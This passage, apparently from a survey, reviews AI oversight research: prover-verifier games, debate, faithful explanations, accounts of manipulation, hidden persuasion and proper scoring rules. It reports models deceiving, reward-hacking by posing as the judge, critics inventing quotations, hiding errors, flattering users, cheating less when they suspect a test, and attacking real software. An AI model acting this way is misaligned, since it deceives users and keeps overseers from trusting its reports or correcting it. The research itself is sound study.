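In the experiments on approval training, a convincing wrong answer could earn as much as a right one. Developers can instead reward a model for convincing a checker only when its answer is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI, and their experiment is probably the strongest case for optimizing an observer's judgment. They call an answer legible if people accept it when it is right and similar-looking wrong answers don't fool them. (In robotics, the word describes motion that reveals a goal.)

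OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) addresses how rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. A model trained this way on grade-school word problems got more of them right, but it began to solve each problem several times over, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimized solutions.

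### A game with a helpful and a sneaky player

The remedy was a game between two language models. The prover, a large model, writes solutions. The verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The researchers know the correct answers and use them throughout. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round, all of them come from the original prover.
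2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then go back to their original state, and the next round begins with a verifier that learns from the latest tricks.

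Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem. The reward that worked best was:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | +v | −v |
| Incorrect, score above average | −v | +v |
| Score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

This reward sometimes favors a persuasive wrong solution over a correct one. In the helpful role, a correct but poorly explained solution with a below-average score earns −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.3 above average earns −0.3. The theory behind the game rules this out, yet a version that always put correctness first worked worse. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different styles in that version, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

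The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3, it was multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic was right, so a checker had to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

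### What people could check, and what clarity cost

Training used no human judgments, so the researchers had to test whether solutions that a small model could follow were also easy for people to follow. They collected nearly 16,000 judgments from contractors with the same 45-second limit. Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems. The method therefore mostly preserved clarity rather than improving it.

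People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

The game improved accuracy less than training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the improvement was half as large. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the model started at about 40%.

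The verifier also had to be the right size. When it had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover's solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

In another variant, the researchers rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, much as RLHF does, but kept retraining the verifier on known answers. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. The human results come from the same flawed pilot, so they don't settle whether a sneaky opponent is necessary.

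### Separating the solver from the explainer

The 2024 experiment used problems that are easy for current models, and later work has changed the method. Kim and Lee removed most of the accuracy loss by splitting the prover's job between two models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

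| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The comparison may overstate the advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original game gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of its low score. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, so it's unclear whether anyone can check them more reliably.

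Researchers don't agree on how to measure this kind of clarity either. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some test whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers, and others test whether a person can read and follow the text. Text can pass the second test while skipping a step that only a stronger model could fill in.

Other successors check answers while a model is in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier queries the model about each answer. Such a verifier can offer a guarantee against every possible prover, but only if someone can specify what counts as a valid proof.

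### Two debaters or one adviser

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different way to help a weak judge, in which two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. As in the story experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model argued for one of two answers, but here only the debaters could read the story, not the judges. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. For comparison, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time, and could write twice as much per argument.

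| What the judge had | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

A single adviser helped judges, especially human ones. But when Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive by having them write up to 16 arguments and keeping the most convincing one, model judges became less accurate. Doing the same with debaters made judges more accurate.

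The reason is visible in a short formula. If a judge accepts a fraction a of an adviser's right answers and a fraction b of its wrong ones, and half of the answers are right, then

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2.

Suppose an adviser is right half the time, and convinces the judge 70% of the time when the adviser is right and 40% when the adviser is wrong. The judge's accuracy is 65%. If a more persuasive adviser raises these rates to 90% and 80%, accuracy falls to 55%. If the adviser always convinces the judge, accuracy is 50%.

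In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and the outcome depends only on the difference between them. Khan and colleagues measured this difference with a chess-style rating. If the side with the right answer has an advantage of A points, it wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)). An advantage of 100 points gives 64%, and 200 points gives 76%, which was the accuracy of the model judges. In their tournament, this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. The formula doesn't guarantee this growth, and if skill helped the wrong side more, better debaters would make judges less accurate.

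More recent evidence suggests that a and b can be close. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a single AI persuader was equally effective at arguing for true and false claims when people were unsure. It was relatively less effective at arguing for false claims when people were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

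Comparing debate with a single adviser can exaggerate the value of debate, because the single adviser, unlike a real assistant, is ordered to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticized this baseline as a way to measure oversight, and instead uses advisers that choose their own answers.

### When debate stops helping

Khan and colleagues tested debates in which the judge couldn't see a text, but the debaters could supply verified excerpts from it. The researchers warn that without such evidence, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks that didn't hide a text from the judge, and found that on these, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

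In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairings of models, debate scored 7 to 16 points higher than a single adviser on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

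Debate had no effect in the other two pairings. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's words as testimony to summarize. For one pairing, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that judges had worked through the problem themselves in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can check both conditions before relying on debate.

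Debate has also helped people whose mistaken beliefs interfere with their judgment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consulting a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known technologies, and about half of its judges started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser.

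The gain with debate was statistically significant, but the two groups had different starting points. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it. With roughly a hundred people per condition, the 9-point difference between the final figures could be due to chance.

Model judges did worse. When the models weren't told to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. A company that tested debate on people and then switched to cheap model judges could lose the benefit without noticing.

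### Training against a critic

Most of these studies tested debate without training the models to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. One model played both solver and critic. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

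Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained fake commentary in which it posed as the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

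The critic also learned to exploit weaknesses in the training setup. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and late in training it rarely did so. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favored. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the judge, although the replies also became more aggressive.

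Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Teaching a critic to argue persuasively for the truth is also hard. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favored, it improved only slowly, even though a version trained to give verdicts itself learned to classify solutions accurately.

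### Plausible and faithful explanations

A clear solution to a math problem is useful even if the model found the answer in some other way, because the reader can check the solution itself. But an explanation of a decision is meant to tell people why the system decided as it did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They warn that when a decision has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

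Suppose a system denies 100 loans, 70 because of low income and 30 because of the applicant's postal code. Raters, who can't see the system's real reasons, find an explanation based on income convincing 80% of the time and one based on postal code 30% of the time. An explainer that always gives the real reason gets approval for 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of its explanations. One that always cites income gets 80%, so training on ratings favors it, although 30 of its explanations are false. Those 30 applicants might raise their income, apply again and be denied again.

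Training an explainer to imitate explanations written by people has a similar weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this training makes explanations plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's decision was correct, and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

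Kim and Lee call their translator faithful because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on a test set. Keeping the answer is a weaker property than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning, since a translation can keep the answer but justify it in a way the solver never used. More generally, rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model does.

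Developers can't easily replace the raters with a measure of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use different proxies whose results can vary between tasks and models. Developers who trained on one of them would face Goodhart's law again.

### What the successful training had in common

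The training that helped differs from ordinary approval training in having known correct answers, an opponent that exposes errors, and a checker that keeps learning. No experiment isolates all three, but the variants allow a rough comparison.

| Training | Correct answers used | Opponent that learns | Checker that learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accuracy rose and people could still check the solutions |
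| Prover rewarded only for the verifier's score | Yes, to retrain the verifier | No | Yes | Verifier generally harder to exploit, no clear benefit for people |
| Solver and critic with a fixed judge | No | Yes | No | Accuracy stayed near its peak for longer |
| Solver alone with a fixed judge | No | No | No | Accuracy fell as reward rose |

A critic that learns can apparently make up for a checker that doesn't learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that didn't learn worked no better than using no critic, presumably because the solver could adapt to it.

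Known correct answers are harder to replace. Kirchner and colleagues used them both to train the verifier and to decide which solutions to reward. They hope that clarity learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they didn't test this. Kenton and colleagues trained without known answers, but on math problems, where a critic can point to a specific wrong step. They caution that when a question has no objectively right answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that merely flatter or sound plausible.

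## Telling honest communication from manipulation

Trying to change someone's belief doesn't by itself make an act manipulative. A robot that bends its path to show which cup it is reaching for is trying to do this, and so are a teacher and an assistant that hides a failed installation. Researchers and philosophers have proposed other tests for manipulation, which give the same result for blatant lies but often give different results for the behavior that training on human approval produces.

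### What the main accounts require

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. "Systematically" rules out accidents, and the definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals. One example is CICERO, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend that sea. The paper also counts sycophancy as deception.

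A stricter tradition requires that the deceiver intend someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Researchers can apply this to software using causal models, which represent what affects what. They ask whether the agent would have acted differently if its action could not have misled anyone. Francis Rhys Ward and coauthors defined deception using causal models in 2023.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation, a broader category, along four dimensions:

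- **Incentive.** Changing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence on the person will serve its objective.
- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

They don't settle on a definition that combines these, but they think manipulation probably requires covertness. On their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced.

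Philosophers have mostly asked what manipulation does to a person's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), one group holds that manipulation bypasses reason, often by escaping notice. This fits subliminal advertising but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Another group sees it as trickery that gives people false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or bad reasons that look like good ones. Michael Klenk instead locates the fault in the manipulator's negligence, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether their method shows people good reasons for doing what the manipulator wants.

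### Four cases compared

The table applies these accounts to an exaggerated reach toward a cup, the robot that carries a single plate to seem less capable, the assistant that hides an error message, and the chatbot that endorses a user's mistake.

| Case | Systematic false belief | Intent to mislead, by the causal test | Carroll and colleagues' four dimensions | Trickery or negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
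| Exaggerated reach | No, because confusion doesn't help the robot | No, because the robot is signaling its true goal | Incentive and intent, with little covertness or harm | No |
| Single plate | Yes for a trusting person, debatable for a rational one | Yes | All four | Yes |
| Hidden error message | Yes | Depends on whether training continues | Incentive, covertness and harm, with intent unclear | Yes |
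| Agreeable answer | Yes | Depends on whether training continues | Incentive and some covertness, with intent unclear and harm variable | Yes, most clearly as negligence |

The causal test gives its clearest result in the plate game, where carrying one plate helps the robot only because it misleads the person about the cost. Carrying one plate earned the robot 2.8 points instead of 2.4. If the person already knew the cost, they would leave the second round to the robot, which would carry one plate and then two, and earn only 3 − 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 2 points.

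It is harder to decide whether the false belief is systematic, because it depends on the person. A rational person, who allows for bluffing, is wrong about this robot but right on average about robots that carry one plate. A trusting person overestimates the cost even on average.

The most exaggerated reach also gave people a false belief, but that belief did not help achieve the planner's objective, so the reach is bad communication rather than deception.

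### Systems without clear intentions

For the hidden error message, the result of the causal test depends on what counts as the agent. Even if the evaluator becomes almost certain that a silent log means a hidden failure, an assistant that has finished training will keep hiding errors, which suggests it has no intention to mislead. But if training continues, the assistant will stop once the evaluator's suspicion passes the threshold. The assistant and its training process together respond to what the evaluator believes, even if the assistant alone doesn't.

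*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same title as the paper by Park and colleagues, has a similar problem. It defines deception as causing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. But a model no longer receives reward once training ends, so it's unclear what it gains by agreeing with a user.

Carroll and colleagues point out that defining manipulation without any reference to intent seems too broad, because the definition would cover a system that misleads someone once while trying out random actions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise uses intent to separate chance effects from a systematic pattern, without assuming that the system plans as a person does.

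Klenk's negligence account fits the agreeable answer well. A reward for agreement is the same whether the user is right or wrong, so training does not teach the model to account for this difference. Klenk wrote the account for people, but when applied to a model, it becomes a claim about what the reward leaves out. Developers can check that claim without settling whether the model has intentions.

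### True statements that mislead

The accounts differ most on selective truth-telling. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a friend about real, recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane.

A hypothetical example shows where the false belief comes from. Half of all products are good, and 80% of reviews are favorable for good products, compared with 40% for the rest. An assistant reads ten reviews of a product and quotes three favorable ones.

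- A customer who assumes that the assistant picked three reviews at random compares 0.8³ = 0.512 with 0.4³ = 0.064. They conclude that the product is 89% likely to be good.
- A customer who knows that the assistant always looks for three favorable reviews learns much less. Nearly every good product has at least three among ten, but so do 83% of bad ones. They put the probability at 55%.

Every quotation is genuine, but the first customer is mistaken about how the assistant chose them. Under Park and colleagues' definition, this counts as deception if many customers make the same mistake. But if the product happens to be good, the assistant has moved this customer closer to the truth. It is then hard to explain what went wrong using an account that requires a false belief. Under the negligence account, the method is wrong whether or not the product is good.

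Most of the objection disappears if the customer knows about the selection. The prosecutor who designs an investigation to win convictions is openly selective, and the judge's beliefs are accurate, so none of these accounts clearly applies. The investigation still gets innocent people convicted, but the prosecutor is changing the judge's beliefs, not theirs.

Sometimes the wording matters even though the information is the same. Patients may be more willing to have an operation if they are told it has a 90% survival rate than if they are told it has a 10% death rate. Some philosophers defend choosing the more encouraging wording because a doctor has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an unavoidable influence can still be used wrongly. A passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival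 out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

### Lies for someone's own good

Some deception is meant to help the person deceived. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) imagines a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. If the user ends up healthier and would have ignored the truth, a person who judges acts by their results may see nothing wrong with the lies.

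Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine searching a building for earthquake victims with a teammate. In one scenario, the searcher falsely reports that an area is clear, which steers the teammate toward a more useful one. In another, the searcher falsely blames a detour on one blocked door, because listing all the real obstacles would take too long. In a third, the searcher secretly blocks the teammate's path so that the teammate will have to unlock a door.

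People split into two camps, for and against misleading a teammate. Overall, they answered almost identically whether a human or a robot was misleading the human teammate. They were more comfortable with misleading a robot, and about 60% approved of telling one the white lie about the door. When the teammate was human, support for that lie and for blocking the path fell if the teammate would later find out.

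People were much more accepting of an explanation that was true but had played no part in the searcher's planning. In the case with two humans, only 15% objected. Such an explanation is plausible but not faithful, so people may tolerate explanations that make a system harder to correct.

These are opinions about an imagined emergency, from about 50 people per group. Whether people accept a lie also depends on what it is about. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. Hiding an error message is closer to the second kind, because it misrepresents how well the assistant did its job.

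A lie meant to help is risky even when judged only by its results. Suppose a robot's map is right 95% of the time, and a lie based on it saves one minute if the map is right and wastes 30 if it is wrong. On average the lie wastes 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1, or about half a minute. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people may judge a teammate that chose to lie more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.

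Lying also damages trust. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that placebos depend on patients' trust in their doctors, and that this trust is likely to erode once patients learn that deception is common. The problem is larger for an assistant with millions of users, because if it is found to have a policy of lying, all of them have reason to doubt it.

The objection from autonomy would remain even if every lie worked and was never discovered. People have a claim to make their own decisions based on real reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution may be doing the right thing, and may even be protecting her autonomy in the long run. Still, it seems it would have been better to help her without manipulation. On this view, a good result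 can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone, but there is still reason to look for an honest method first.

Consent can remove that reason. Athletes expect feints, and audiences want a drama to play on their emotions. A student can ask an app to steer them toward more mathematics. The person agrees in advance to a kind of influence, even if they can't see each instance of it.

### Whether hidden persuasion is stronger

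If covertness is central to manipulation, it matters how well hidden persuasion works. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 American voters who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. One group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

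The hidden campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change could be due to chance (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so this comparison doesn't show that hiding an aim makes persuasion weak. The chatbot with the hidden aim raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. When the topic did come up, the chatbot typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never received the argument doubles the effect on the three-question scale, from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations. The open conversation's effect was 0.36.

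Another test in the same study comes closer to separating the effect of secrecy from that of quantity. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to present social media favorably. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and by 0.101 three weeks later. The topic was different, but the result suggests that hidden persuasion can work when the conversation stays on the subject.

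Users of the hidden campaign's chatbot also rated it slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open conversation raised the persuasion rating by 1.55, yet people still changed their minds.

Velez and colleagues also took 437 opening messages from conversations in which the hidden chatbot had raised the topic, and generated replies to them under both the hidden and the open instruction. A public reward model scored the replies generated under the hidden instruction 0.41 standard deviations higher. Approval training that used such scores could favor persuasion that people are less likely to recognize.

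Current AI systems are very effective at open persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

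Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people the researchers reached again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

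A person can therefore know that someone is trying to persuade them without knowing which claims are false. A definition based only on hidden aims would not cover this case, but Park and colleagues' definition would if the false claims served to persuade. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

### How to measure manipulation

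Carroll and colleagues suggest ways to measure each of their four dimensions:

- For incentive, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's action, through the person's beliefs, to the reward. A tutoring program rewarded for what students learn has such a path too, so finding one shows only where to look.
- For intent, they can change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.
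- For covertness, they can ask people what they noticed. The question itself may prompt people to say yes, so the researchers need a comparison group, such as the one Velez and colleagues used.
- For harm, they need to know how the person would have changed without the system. Random assignment provides an estimate, but someone still has to judge which changes are bad.

Researchers can also measure how users' beliefs change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots with hidden incentives shift users' beliefs during everyday requests for advice. It measures that shift to test whether an interface that exposes manipulative tactics can counter them.

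A shift in someone's beliefs isn't enough to distinguish manipulation from teaching, but measuring those beliefs again after explaining the system's methods might be. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as working only because the person is unaware of how it works. Researchers could therefore tell people how the system chose what to show them and see how much of the shift remains. In the review example, the customer's belief would fall from 89% to 55%. The effect of a robot's legible reach should remain, since someone who knows why the robot bends its path can read the motion more easily.

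The disclosure test detects the problem that matters most in RLHF, which is approval that depends on the evaluator not knowing how the agent earned it. It is incomplete, though, because a feint in sport fails it without being wrong, and nagging passes it although many philosophers call nagging manipulative.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests of this kind are useful only if a model behaves in them as it does elsewhere, and some models behave better when they recognize a test.

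In a quick and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. In some other tasks, Fable 5.2 gave such a convincing but false account of its solutions that peralice at first blamed the graders for marking them as cheating.

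These rates show how much less evidence a test can provide when a model suspects it is being tested. Testers might think they are equally likely to have a model that cheats 7% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, or an opportunist that cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% otherwise. They watch ten independent attempts and see no cheating.

| How often the opportunist suspects a test | Odds that the testers are watching the consistent model |
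|---|---|
| Never | 31 to 1 |
| In 80% of attempts | 1.8 to 1 |
| Always | 1 to 1 |

If the opportunist always suspects a test, ten clean attempts reveal nothing about which model it is, and neither would a thousand.

Asking a model whether it suspects a test, or waiting for it to say so, may not help much. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic also looks for this awareness in a model's internal activity, and found that it shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company says little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

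A model that thinks it is being graded usually has a reason to behave well, so its bad behavior is stronger evidence than its good behavior. A developer might still excuse an attack by saying that the model thought its victims were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this excuse after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a UK government test. In reconstructions of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

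## Ways to change the reward so that misleading the observer does not pay

Tests are a weak safeguard against models that recognize them, so it helps if training never rewards misleading behavior. Developers can change what the reward measures, when evaluators give it, which of the agent's effects count, who the evaluators are, and how strongly training optimizes for their approval.

We can compare these changes using the example of the assistant that hides a failed CUDA installation. With a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, logging errors is worth 3.5 points and hiding them is worth 3, but hiding looks worth 4.5 to the observer.

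### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A designer can reward the agent when the observer's belief is right instead of when it is favorable. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they report the true probability. The logarithmic score, for example, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened. It is 0 for an observer who was certain and right, −0.69 for one who gave the truth 50%, and −2.30 for one who gave it 10%.

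Suppose an assistant describes a used car, and its evidence gives the car a 70% chance of being sound.

| Buyer's belief that the car is sound | Reward for a favorable belief | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.61 |
| 95% | 0.95 | −0.93 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −1.39 |

The first reward keeps rising with the buyer's confidence. The average log score is highest when the buyer's confidence matches the evidence, and it falls steeply if the buyer becomes more confident than that. Three in ten such cars are faulty, and the assistant loses 4.6 points for each faulty car that the buyer was 99% sure was sound.

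Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a small language model with this score:

1. They took a trivia question with a known answer and had the model write a paragraph about its topic.
2. A reader used the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability. To keep costs down, trained networks played the reader.
3. The model earned the log of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

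The trained model stated its confidence in words and percentages throughout its paragraphs. Readers' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely than it did with a model trained directly for factual correctness, and they were right at least as often. This held for human readers too. The small model was about as well calibrated as GPT-4, although it got far more facts wrong. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to people who rely entirely on the model.

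The method requires known correct answers, which here came from a trivia collection. Forecasts can instead be scored against what later happens. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as training rewards, with everything else held fixed. All five favor honest probabilities in theory, but the models trained on them forecast differently. The model trained on the log score had the best calibration, while one trained on a squared-error rule was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

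Scoring a forecast against what later happens works less well when the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose treatment A cures 40% of patients and treatment B cures 10%. An honest forecaster leads patients to choose A and gets an average log score of −0.67. If it falsely claims that B cures 41%, patients choose B, most of them stay ill, and its average score rises to −0.56. The forecaster gains by steering patients to the worse treatment because the result is easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that scoring rules which allow this kind of gain don't reliably reward correct forecasts of what would happen under each action.

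Developers can also penalize a model for the false beliefs its listener forms during a conversation. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a model play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. They measured how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs about the house moved during the conversation. In 60 dialogues, this measure tracked people's ratings of deceptiveness better than four alternatives did.

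Training against the measure cut it from 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model to 0.11. The seller's success at its task also fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice. Some of the lost success may have come from misleading buyers, and an honest seller would have to give that part up. A gentler method, fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues, lowered the measure to 0.25 with almost no loss of task success. In all of these tests the buyer was another language model, and the judge knew the true facts about the house.

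A model can emphasize facts selectively even when every statement it makes is true. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrollment.

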